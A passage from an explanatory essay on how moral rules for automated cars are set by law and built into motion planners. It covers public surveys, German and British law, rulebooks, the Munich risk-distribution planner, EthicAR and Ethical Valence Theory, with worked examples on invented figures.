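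Another of Lin's cases is harder to answer by appealing to tyre grip. An automated car has stopped at a junction while children cross in front of it. Its sensors detect a pickup truck about to hit it from behind, which would give the passenger whiplash at worst. The road to the right is clear, so the car pulls out of the way, and the truck hits the children. Perception and control have both worked correctly, and the car has avoided a collision. It has also obeyed the RSS rule to avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another, unless moving aside counts as causing the truck to hit the children. Lin thinks it does, and compares the car to someone who removes a shield that was protecting another person from gunfire.

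An engineer can reply that the car failed to predict the truck's path through the empty space, but a better forecast alone wouldn't keep the car where it was. The planner would also need a term for harm to people the car itself will never touch, and a weight for that harm against its passenger's whiplash. That weight is a moral quantity, even if the engineer calls it collision avoidance. Lin adds that a programmer has months to think about such cases and so lacks a startled driver's excuse, which raises the separate question of who is responsible.

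### Programs that work out what is right

Goodall and Lin drew on an older research programme. In their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen suggested that driverless trains might bring the first real trolley cases, as Nyholm (2023) recalls in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. They distinguished top-down methods, which start from stated principles, from bottom-up methods, which learn from examples, and recommended a mixture. Goodall borrows their comparison with raising a child, whose parents enforce limits on behaviour while the child is still learning to think about right and wrong. His first two phases follow the same plan.

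Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, went further and built working programs with their colleagues. Goodall describes three. Jeremy, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, multiplied the intensity of a pleasure or pain by its duration and probability, all of which the user estimated. W.D. was named after W. D. Ross, who held that we have several basic duties, none of which always comes first. MedEthEx applied the same approach to medicine, using whole-number scores for how far each possible action fulfilled or violated each duty. It learned how to balance the duties from cases that experts had already judged, and could then report which action was right and which duties determined the answer.

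MedEthEx is closer to Moor's explicit ethical agent than any motion planner, since it resolves conflicts between principles and gives a reason. But a person did much of the moral work before the program started, by recognising which duties were at stake and scoring them. A car would have to do this itself from camera images in a fraction of a second. The program also relied on experts who could judge the training cases, and it isn't obvious whose judgement should count for road crashes.

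### Asking the public

One option is to take the machine's moral rules from the public. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which *Science* published the following year, reported six online surveys of US residents. Each had between 182 and 451 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each. In the first survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for an automated car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. In the third, approval fell when participants imagined a family member in the car with them, but it stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

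The answers changed when the researchers asked what people would buy. On a scale of 1 to 100, the median likelihood of buying a car that always protected its passengers was 50. For a car that would sacrifice the buyer and a relative to save more people, it was 19. Participants didn't want the government to impose such cars either. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 without regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma: people want others to ride in self-sacrificing cars but prefer a self-protective one for themselves. A law requiring self-sacrifice might increase total deaths if it discouraged people from buying cars that are otherwise safer.

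In 2015 the participants judged a product none of them could buy, and the researchers warned that opinion might change. Most driverless trips with Waymo and its rivals are now taxi rides, so passengers never choose a model with one setting or the other. That may weaken the dilemma, though worried passengers can still refuse to ride.

The same three researchers then helped put the question to a far larger public. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website, launched in June 2016, that showed visitors 13 imaginary crashes per session. In each, visitors chose whether the car stayed on course or swerved, with one choice killing a group of one to five characters and the other killing a second group. The site varied nine factors, including the characters' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were people or pets, whether they were in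 the car or on the road, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. It collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, so visitors spared the younger side about three times in four. Visitors had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. When Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their results, the preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia than in one made up largely of Latin American countries. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and those from more unequal countries favoured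 high-status characters more strongly.

The researchers acknowledge that their visitors chose to take part and may not represent their countries. They also acknowledge that the site was unrealistic, because the outcome of every crash was certain and the car always knew who everyone was. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, make the more damaging criticism that the apparent preference for treating people unequally comes from forcing them to choose. When they asked how cars should be programmed and let people answer that the car should treat both groups equally, this was the most common answer on every question except the one about saving many people or few.

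So the Moral Machine provides poor evidence that the public wants cars to favour children or executives. The preference for saving more people held up under both methods. However, "treat them equally" is still too vague for a planner to follow. If the car must hit one of two people, it could choose at random, stay on course, or pick the lower impact speed, each of which treats them equally in some sense.

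Other critics object to using surveys at all. Nyholm reports the philosopher John Harris's view that a society should settle matters of life and death by slow legal and moral deliberation, not by gut reactions to cartoons. The scholar Nassim JafariNaimi objects that dilemmas of this kind reduce ethics to numbers and leave out the uncertainty and long-term effects of real decisions. Awad and colleagues partly agree with Harris, since they don't think policymakers should simply adopt the results. But then somebody has to decide which results to adopt. Anyone who keeps the preference for saving more lives but discards the preference for saving executives over homeless people is relying on a moral judgement that the survey didn't supply.

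### A moral answer or a political one

Himmelreich, who doubted that a fast-moving car would have enough control to face a trolley case, also objects that people disagree about which moral principles are true. Any rule that philosophers derive from trolley cases will therefore rest on principles that many citizens reject, but a rule for public roads needs broad acceptance. On this view, society needs a fair compromise between people who disagree, and a trolley case is the wrong tool for finding it because it concerns what one person should do.

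Keeling agrees that the rules need broad acceptance but denies that this excludes moral arguments. Nearly everyone accepts the laws against theft and murder, which rest partly on moral arguments. He also points out that acceptance may be necessary but not sufficient. If it were, the right rules would depend only on what people happened to prefer, and a society that voted for immoral rules would have made no mistake. And if killing really is morally different from letting die, that is a reason to build the distinction into the car, whether or not it is popular. Keeling concludes that the moral design problem is only partly political.

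The comparison with murder is weaker than he needs it to be. Hardly anyone thinks murder should be legal, whereas Bonnefon's participants disagreed about sacrificing a passenger, and their own views were arguably inconsistent. When people disagree this much, moral arguments can rule out some options and give citizens reasons for others, but some institution still has to choose. Germany and Britain have done so in very different ways.

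### What German and British law require

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated and connected driving. Under rule 7, human life comes before animal life in a dilemma. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age or sex. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The same rule bars those who create the risk of driving from sacrificing people who have no part in it. Awad and colleagues noted that the ban on using age "clearly clashes" with the preference for sparing children that visitors to their website expressed, and predicted a strong backlash the first time an automated car sacrificed a child.

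A designer who followed rule 9 would have to keep estimates of age and sex out of the crash calculation, but could include a count of people. The last part of the rule is the most demanding, because the software would have to distinguish people taking part in the traffic from bystanders, such as a person sitting outside a café, and never steer at a bystander, even to save several passengers.

The commission's rules were only advice, but in 2021 the German parliament turned some of them into law by adding section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. The section requires every car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If danger to human lives is unavoidable, it must not weight those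 lives by personal characteristics. The Bavarian research institute bidt cites German law and the ethics code as examples of how rules can guide how these cars are programmed.

To comply, a designer first needs perception that can tell a person from a dog or a parked car, and then a planner that chooses wrecking the car over killing the person. Goodall's ordering of death, injury and property damage would meet much of this requirement, and a cost function can express that ordering by giving human life a very large weight. By Evans's figures, a planner with data on people's ages could predict deaths more accurately, but the law's ban on personal characteristics forbids using that data to choose between lives. The moral rule therefore overrides better information, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that perception and control are enough.

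The ban needn't stop a car from recognising children. The software may need to classify a pedestrian as a child to predict that she might run after a ball, and it can slow the car for that reason. But once the car can't avoid endangering either her or an adult, the software can't value her life more or less than the adult's. If the software is hand-written, an inspector can check which calculations use the child classification. In a learned driving system, it may be impossible to separate using age to predict movement from using it to value lives, so the company would have to test how the car behaves when only the person's age changes. The statute also leaves open whether a car should hit one person to save five.

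Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles, after consulting industry, road users and road-safety groups, and to lay it before Parliament. This is close to the political settlement Himmelreich had in mind. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The Act contains no rule about victims. In June 2025 ministers planned small passenger pilots for spring 2026 and the full scheme for the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the standard is law in 2026, but the authorisation scheme that will apply it hasn't started.

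The British standard requires a designer to reach a level of performance and provide evidence of it, using any software that achieves this. The evidence might include crash rates or a comparison with a simulated human like Waymo's Reference Driver, provided that the simulated human is careful and competent. An engineer who thinks perception and control are enough could accept all of this. But both of the Act's conditions concern overall safety. A fleet that greatly reduced deaths among car passengers while slightly increasing them among cyclists could satisfy both, unless the published principles add something about how risk is shared. Goodall, following Lin, gives a nearly identical example of a safety gain that the public might refuse. A company could rule this out by putting a limit on cyclists' risk into the planner, as some researchers have done, but the Act itself doesn't require one.

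## How moral rules are put into a motion planner

If a company decided to limit the risk its cars impose on cyclists, its engineers could build the limit into the motion planner in two basic ways. A hard constraint rules out every path that exceeds the limit, however quick or comfortable the path is. A weighted cost adds a penalty to such a path's score, but a big enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty.

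Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton, engineers at Stanford University, matched constraints and cost functions to two kinds of moral theory. Deontological ethics holds that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, such as killing Foot's patient for his organs. A constraint likewise rules out a path whatever its advantages. Consequentialist ethics judges an act by its results as a whole, so a good result can make up for a bad one. A cost function similarly adds up a path's advantages and drawbacks. Thornton, Gerdes and two colleagues developed the idea in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into Automated Vehicle Control* (2017). *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) still distinguishes planners based on deontological reasoning from those based on risk and cost functions.

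Whether a rule is coded as a constraint or a cost changes how the car drives. If the double line in Lin's example is a constraint, the car stays behind the fallen branch, but if crossing the line only adds a cost, the car goes round once the delay is long enough. Using costs can also let the planner make trade-offs it shouldn't, such as accepting more risk to a cyclist to save time.

### Three paths past a cyclist

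Suppose an automated car must pass a cyclist while another car approaches. Path A stays in the lane and passes close to her, path B goes a little over the centre line, and path C goes well over it. The risks below are invented and far higher than on a real road.

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total | Largest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
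| B | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| C | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.013 |

A planner that puts its passenger first picks A. One that minimises total risk picks C. One that protects whoever is worst off picks B, because nobody's risk under B exceeds 0.008. Capping each person's risk at 0.010 also leads to B, since the cap rules out A and C.

Path C is favoured because it does the least total harm. If a severity of 1 stands for a death, a thousand such encounters would produce harm equal to 18 deaths on path C and 20 on path B. Someone who prefers B must therefore accept two more deaths in exchange for a fairer distribution of harm. The oncoming driver can object that C puts most of the danger on him, when another path would have left nobody with so much. A defender of C can answer that people change places, and that someone equally likely to be the passenger, the cyclist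 or the driver is safest if every car minimises total harm. This answer is weaker if some people always cycle and others always drive.

A weighted cost can produce any of these choices. If the planner minimises total risk but counts the passenger's risk k times, it switches from C to A when k is more than 6. If it instead adds w times the largest individual risk to the total, it switches from C to B when w is more than 0.4. An engineer who set w at 0.3 could truthfully say that the planner takes account of the worst-off person, although the added term would not change the planner's choice in this case.

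A constraint can also cause difficulty, though it seems to avoid such haggling. If the cap is lowered to 0.005, every path exceeds it, and the planner needs a fallback because the car is already moving. If the fallback is to minimise total risk, the car takes C and the oncoming driver's risk is 0.013. Nobody's risk was above 0.008 under the looser cap, so the stricter one has made the worst-off person less safe.

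Engineers often deal with this by letting the planner break the constraint at a very high price. In place of "every risk must be at most 0.005", it minimises

cost + M × s, where every risk must be at most 0.005 + s

Here s is the size of the breach, which can't be negative, and M is a very large number. The planner keeps s at zero when it can, and otherwise makes it as small as possible. In the example it picks B, which exceeds the cap by only 0.003. However, this turns the constraint into a very steep penalty whose weight, M, the engineer has to choose, so the line between the two moral theories is less clear in software than in philosophy.

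### Rulebooks

Ranking the rules avoids the need for a number like M. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes how nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv, ranked its rules. Each rule is a function that takes a possible outcome, including the movements of everyone in the scene, and returns a number for how badly that outcome violates the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority.

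Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some higher-ranked rule. When the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next rule only to break a tie, as a dictionary orders words by first letter, then by second.

This system ranks outcomes as better or worse and rules none out. Censi and colleagues focus on what the car should do when it has to break a rule. A speed-limit rule that returns 1 for any speeding gives the car no reason to slow down once it is over the limit, so they suggest measuring how long the car speeds, or multiplying that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can.

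A rulebook handles the fallen branch if "don't block the road" ranks above "don't cross the line". It also handles the strict cap above. If the top rule measures how far the largest risk exceeds 0.005, path B violates it by 0.003, C by 0.008 and A by 0.015, so the planner chooses B without using weights.

The ranking of rules need not be complete. Censi and colleagues describe a car overtaking an obstacle under one rule to stay in its lane and another to leave enough clearance. Both rules rank below getting past the obstacle and above keeping the path short. Neither ranks above the other, so the manufacturer can choose. When the researchers put clearance first, their planner took the car over the lane boundary, and when they put lane-keeping first, it squeezed past inside the lane. They imagine an international rulebook that each country could extend by settling priorities it leaves open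 or by adding new rules at the bottom. They prove that neither step can reverse a strict preference in the original.

The moral importance of the order is clearest in a test on nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe. The researchers simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and moving slowly towards the car. The Zoe was doing 9.5 m/s (34 km/h), and they limited its braking to 3.5 m/s², so it couldn't stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the researchers ranked collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse than those somebody else would have caused, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle travelling the wrong way.

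So under the second rulebook, the planner chose a faster crash in which the car would not be at fault. Censi and colleagues say that this ranking fully captures the idea behind RSS, Mobileye's safety model. The ranking is defensible, since people who keep to their own lane shouldn't have to suffer for others' mistakes. But it puts avoiding blame ahead of preventing injury, however severe the injury, and a small child who runs into the road is also, in a legal sense, the cause of the collision.

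The general weakness of a ranked list is that it sets no limit on how much can be lost on lower rules for a small gain on a higher one. Suppose a fourth path, D, has a largest risk that exceeds the 0.005 cap by 0.0031 and a total risk of 0.010, half that of B. A planner using the rulebook still picks B, because B exceeds the cap by slightly less, 0.003. With a weighted cost, it would pick D, as most people surely would. Censi and colleagues allow engineers to merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, which solves the problem but requires someone to choose weights again.

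Censi and colleagues wrote that nuTonomy's production code used about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, arranged in about a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top and considered the order of the other groups open to discussion. They thought the priorities for safety and liability should come from public regulation after informed debate, rather than from engineers.

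### The Munich planner

The most developed attempt to share out risk fairly comes from the Technical University of Munich. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp combined five principles in one planner and released the code. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2023.

Ordinary driving already moves risk from one person to another, which is the reason for such a planner. Geisslinger's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, describes an automated car between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right puts the cyclist in more danger, and moving left puts the car's own passengers in more danger. A manufacturer whose customers want protection has an incentive to program the car to drive closer to the cyclist.

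#### Estimating the harm

A neural network predicts where other road users will go, with a margin of error, and this gives the probability of a collision on each path. The harm depends mostly on how abruptly a collision would change each party's speed. For party A in a collision with party B,

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a car of 1,800 kg doing 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who is doing 18 km/h and weighs 90 kg with her bicycle. The speeds differ by 32 km/h. Her speed changes by about 30.5 km/h and the car's by 1.5, so nearly all the violence of the collision falls on her.

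A second formula converts this change into a harm between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants come from US crash records, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and for vulnerable road users. The value of c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The researchers left out age and sex, as German law requires when lives are in danger, and also damage to property. They deliberately avoided deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. A person's risk on a path is the highest value that probability times harm reaches along it.

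#### The five principles

The planner treats the maximum acceptable risk, R_max, as a constraint. It sorts paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above R_max, and valid. It always chooses from the best level that contains a path. Geisslinger and colleagues give the example of overtaking a cyclist, where the planner rejects any path that exceeds the limit as long as the car can stay behind her. With a limit of zero, the car would never move, because every path on a real road carries some risk.

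Among valid paths, the planner minimises the sum of three costs, for risk, comfort and progress. If no path is valid, it ignores comfort and progress and minimises the risk cost alone. The other four principles make up that cost. With n people at risk,

J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

J_E = the sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of people / the number of pairs

J_M = (the largest Hᵢ)^γ

J_R = (r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ) / n

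J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B, which the researchers call the Bayes principle, is the average risk, and minimising it is the consequentialist part of the formula. J_E stands for equal treatment and grows with the differences between people's risks. J_M, which protects the worst-off, is the greatest harm that anybody could suffer on the path, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1 to keep this term from outweighing the others.

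J_R accounts for responsibility. Each person gets a number r, at least 0 and less than 1, and the planner discounts their risk by that fraction. (The preprint leaves out the division by n, but the researchers' explanation requires it, since without it the planner could gain by putting a responsible person in more danger.) Someone who breaks a traffic rule gets a higher r, as does a driver who rear-ends another car. Motor vehicles always get a small r because their mass makes them dangerous. This gives pedestrians and cyclists a stronger claim to protection, an idea also found in Ethical Valence Theory.

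J_R can have a large effect. On the three paths above, the average risk is lowest on C. If the cyclist has broken a traffic rule and the planner gives her an r of 0.5, with 0 for everyone else, the discounted averages are 0.0043 for A, 0.0053 for B and 0.0057 for C. The planner then chooses A, where her risk is ten times her risk on C. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that the principle discourages people who know that automated cars will stop from stepping in front of them. They also admit that a careless pedestrian differs morally from one who is running for his life, and that software can't be expected to have full information about such cases. They leave to later research how much r should rise for each kind of violation.

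#### What equal weights do

Geisslinger and colleagues didn't propose final weights for the principles. They thought the weights should come from a social consensus, and they tested the planner with equal weights. The dissertation later took its weights from a survey experiment on people's preferences among the principles, so it raises the same question as the Moral Machine about which public preferences a car should follow.

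Equal weights don't give the principles equal influence. To apply J_M to the three paths, suppose the worst harm anyone could suffer is 0.40 on A, 0.60 on B and 0.65 on C.

| Term | A | B | C | Path it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk, J_B | 0.0077 | 0.0067 | 0.0060 | C |
| Inequality, J_E | 0.0127 | 0.0013 | 0.0073 | B |
| Worst harm, J_M, with γ = 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 | A |
| Sum | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.66 | A |

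Each principle favours a different path. With γ at 1, J_M is so much larger than the others that it alone determines the result. The planner chooses A, where the cyclist bears the greatest risk in the whole example, because a crash with her would be likelier but milder than the worst crash on B. Raising γ shrinks J_M, and at 9 the planner chooses B. A seemingly technical exponent therefore determines whether the car passes close to the cyclist. With a cap of 0.010, the exponent would not matter, because only B would be allowed.

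#### The simulated drives

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios from the CommonRoad collection, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. The scenarios covered towns, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. The team compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the automated car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. The responsibility principle played no part, because the simulated road users didn't react to the car.

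Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the researchers compared the 100 highest values for each group of road users. The ethical planner put the automated car's passengers at only slightly more risk than the selfish one did, and it greatly reduced the risk to everyone else, especially vulnerable road users. Pedestrians and cyclists gained more safety than the passengers lost. Vulnerable road users still bore more risk than people in cars, because a collision hurts them more. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a summary by IEAI, the Munich ethics institute that took part, reports as the main finding that cyclists face higher risks when cars act selfishly.

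This is good evidence that the planner follows its formula, but weaker evidence that cyclists would be safer, because the researchers measured success with the same risk estimates that the planner was minimising. When they added up the harm from collisions in the simulations, the total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes, and both explanations are plausible.

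#### The critics

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) is a two-page comment on the paper, published in the same journal. Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios, according to the summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026).

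The maximin principle illustrates the complaint about context. Geisslinger and colleagues take it from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it to choose a society's basic institutions, which people have to live with all their lives. It isn't obvious that the same principle should decide how far a car moves to the left. Rawls was also concerned with how people fare overall, whereas J_M measures a single possible injury and ignores its probability.

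The three-path table shows how the principles can conflict. That alone doesn't refute the planner, since the researchers argue that no single principle is enough and the weights are meant to settle conflicts. A critic can answer that a weighted sum settles them without giving a reason. The car took path A because 0.42 is less than 0.61, and none of the moral theories behind the terms explains why they should be added together. Medical ethics has had a similar dispute over whether doctors can work from a list of principles drawn from different theories, and Kirchmair and Paulo cite books from both sides.

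The Munich group does not appear to have replied directly, though Geisslinger's dissertation, submitted in October 2023, discusses the choice of principles.

### Training a car on ethical risk

The Munich planner calculates risks and weights while the car is driving. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used much of the same formula to train a driving system called EthicAR through reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. EthicAR earned reward for keeping up speed, making progress and reaching its destination, and lost it for harsh changes in acceleration, collisions and leaving the road.

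They recorded ethical risk separately, as a cost made up of Munich's terms for average risk, inequality and worst harm. Training aimed for the highest reward that kept the expected total cost D below a limit η. The method does this by adjusting a multiplier λ in

reward − λ × (D − η)

λ rises when the cost is over the limit, which penalizes risky driving more heavily, and falls when the cost is under it. The software thus finds the weight that keeps the cost within the limit on average. Somebody still has to choose η, and Li and Okhrin tried 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0.

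Dangerous moments are so rare in recorded traffic that the software hardly learned from them at first. Li and Okhrin therefore made it revisit an experience more often when it had badly mispredicted the reward or the cost. They trained it in a simulator on 1,300 real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, recorded in six US cities, and tested it on 75 scenes it hadn't seen. They compared it with a selfish version, trained only on the car's own risk, and with a standard system with no risk cost. The table gives the average risks in the test.

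| System | Risk to others at η = 0.6 / 0.75 / 1.0 | Car's own risk at η = 0.6 / 0.75 / 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (no limit) | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.099 / 0.157 / 0.119 | 0.041 / 0.044 / 0.025 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.071 / 0.088 / 0.099 | 0.029 / 0.031 / 0.031 |

The ethical version put other people at the least risk under every limit. It was also safer for its own passengers than the selfish version at the two stricter limits, but not at 1.0. Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the car, which makes sense because a collision involves both.

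The table also partly supports engineers who think careful driving is enough. At the strictest limit, the selfish version alone cut the risk to others from 0.398 to 0.099, and adding concern for others lowered it only slightly more, to 0.071. The values for individual scenes had a spread of about 0.07 around each of the last two averages, so 75 scenes can't establish the size of the difference between them with any confidence.

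A moral term in training doesn't guarantee better behaviour. In a version without the network's memory of earlier moments, the ethical cost at the strictest limit led to more risk for others than the selfish cost (0.213 against 0.158). The standard system also has moral quantities in its reward function, which deducts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, though it also deducts 15 for leaving the road.

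In one test scene, which resembles the cyclist example, the car follows a cyclist on a two-lane road while traffic is jammed in the opposite lane. The standard system tried to overtake as soon as it had steered clear of her path, leaving an uncomfortably small gap. EthicAR stayed behind her, and the highest risk it posed to others was 0.1. Its training objective gave cyclists no special priority, although Li and Okhrin say a weight for cyclists would be simple to add.

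Li and Okhrin did all of this in simulation and assumed that perception worked reliably. To calculate the risk to pedestrians and cyclists during training, they used the paths these people later took, with random error added, instead of predicting them. A car on the road can't know those paths in advance, and these are the people the system is supposed to protect. Li and Okhrin name proper predictions for pedestrians and cyclists as the next step.

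EthicAR also complicates the idea of an explicit moral rule, because its principles shaped the network during training, but the finished network doesn't need to calculate anyone's risk when it drives. An inspector could read the training objective, but only tests would show how much of it the network had learned.

### Ethical planners on the road

No company is publicly known to run a planner like Munich's or EthicAR in a commercial fleet. When the Munich paper came out, the Technical University of Munich said it had validated the software only in simulation and would test it on the road with its research vehicle, EDGAR. Companies rarely publish their cost functions, so a fleet could be using a similar term without outsiders knowing.

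Rulebooks have come closest to putting moral rules into a working motion planner. NuTonomy's 15 rules were in production code in 2019, for cars that drove themselves within a limited area, although Censi and colleagues cautioned that their description didn't necessarily represent the company's products. The self-driving business of Aptiv, nuTonomy's owner, later became part of Motional, which has since redesigned its system around large AI models and may or may not still use the rulebook.

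## The case that moral reasoning belongs to designers and not to the machine

People chose the ranks, caps and weights in all of those planners, and the software then did the arithmetic. Some philosophers and engineers think this is true of every machine, and that its designers do all the moral reasoning.

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) defend this view for cars in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*. They want engineers to stop trying to simulate human moral reasoning and to build machines that do as little harm as possible. Despite the title, they don't want cars that ignore ethics.

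### Symbols without meaning

Evans and colleagues base their argument on what a computer does. It runs algorithms, which manipulate symbols by fixed rules, and only programmers and users give those symbols meaning. An image labelled "cat" gives a program no idea what a cat is. Training doesn't change this, because a trained network captures statistical patterns in its data without understanding why its designers wanted them. Moral deliberation draws on concepts such as dignity and fairness. It also draws on education, history and an understanding of the situation, which nobody can reduce to numbers. They conclude that machines can't make ethical decisions, although what machines do can matter morally to people.

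They illustrate this with an imaginary coffee machine that has no coin slot. Customers stand in front of it and stare, and its program determines who gets a cup. Suppose people notice that it often serves young men and never old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, but to the women it refuses, this is discrimination. An ordinary coffee machine responds to a command, but this one acts without one, as does an automated car. The people affected don't control what such a machine does to them, so its designers have to build limits into the program.

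A functionalist would reply that a machine which acts like a moral agent is one, whatever it understands. *Moral zombies* rejects this reply and points out that engineers may never build a machine whose behaviour fully matches a human agent's. Better engineering could remove that doubt. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* makes a deeper objection based on virtue ethics, which concerns a person's character as well as their acts. A virtuous person does the right thing for the right reasons, and on this account a machine can't act for reasons because it has no experiences.

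The objection matters more for assigning praise and blame than for protecting pedestrians, who mainly need the car to stop. The argument about meaning also doesn't rule out moral terms in the software. A planner can comply with the German ban on weighting lives by age without understanding dignity, as long as its formula leaves age out.

### Structural and tactical ethics

Evans and colleagues call one part of the designers' work structural ethics, which concerns how people build and run the machine, including whether the company discloses its limits, protects users' privacy and remains accountable. Tactical ethics concerns what the machine does to particular people, and whether this matches what they and society expect. A company could be completely open about a coffee machine without settling who should get the last dose of sugar when one customer is very thirsty and the other has dangerously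 low blood sugar.

They hold that a car raises only structural questions in normal driving, because it can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once. Tactical ethics applies when those claims conflict, as in an unavoidable crash or a risky manoeuvre. This boundary is hard to maintain. In Geisslinger's example, a car driving between a truck and a cyclist shifts risk from one party to another even though no crash is expected. The formulas that Evans and colleagues propose weight people's safety in all driving, including normal driving.

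### Ethical Valence Theory

Ethical Valence Theory is a proposal for tactical ethics. In this theory, the passenger of a self-driving car and everyone near it have a claim to safety. A person's claim is stronger the more seriously the car could injure them, so a pedestrian's claim may outweigh a passenger's.

The designers then give each person a valence, a weight that strengthens that person's claim according to features the public considers relevant. These features, which the designers rank, might include age group, gender and type of road user. Finally, they choose a "profile", a rule for settling conflicts between claims. Under the profile that Evans and colleagues call risk-averse altruist, the car protects whoever has the highest valence, as long as the risk to its passenger isn't severe.

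Evans and colleagues want valences to reflect vulnerability, fairness or liability, and not a person's popularity, which they think the Moral Machine measured. However, section 1e would prevent a German designer from using one of their sample rules, which protects the most vulnerable road user unless this would kill a child.

#### Normal driving

The planner looks ahead through the situations that each action could lead to, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Part of the reward is for performance, such as keeping to the lane. Another part is for the consequences to others:

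consequences = traffic-code score + Σ wᵢ × proximity scoreᵢ

The proximity score penalises the car for moving towards the predicted path of road user i, and wᵢ reflects the strength of that person's claim relative to the passenger's. In a 2020 version, the collision penalty was the same whoever the car hit. In the new version, wᵢ also multiplies the collision penalty, so the car slows down or leaves more room for someone with a stronger claim.

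#### Unavoidable collisions

If the planner predicts that every available action will end in a collision, it stops considering performance and compares harms. The harm to person k is

hₖ = cₖ × the change in that person's velocity

where cₖ is a constant for vulnerability, based on the probability of serious injury. The planner weights these harms by their probability to get the expected harm. The formula is cruder than Munich's, since it treats a change of 40 km/h as exactly twice as bad as one of 20. In the study that Davnall cites, the danger to pedestrians rose much more steeply than that.

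Evans and colleagues offer three rules for comparing these harms. Suppose a cyclist suddenly enters an automated car's lane while another car approaches. The automated car can brake in its lane and hit the cyclist at low speed, or swerve and hit the oncoming car. Braking would change the cyclist's velocity by 18 km/h and the passenger's by 1 km/h. Swerving would change the passenger's and the oncoming driver's by 30 km/h each. If both collisions are certain and the constants are 3 for a cyclist and 1 for someone in a car, these invented figures give the following harms.

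| | Brake in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 54 | 0 |
| Passenger | 1 | 30 |
| Oncoming driver | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 55 | 60 |

The utilitarian rule multiplies each person's harm by their valence and minimises the sum. The car brakes when the valences are equal, but swerves if the cyclist's is a tenth higher than the others'.

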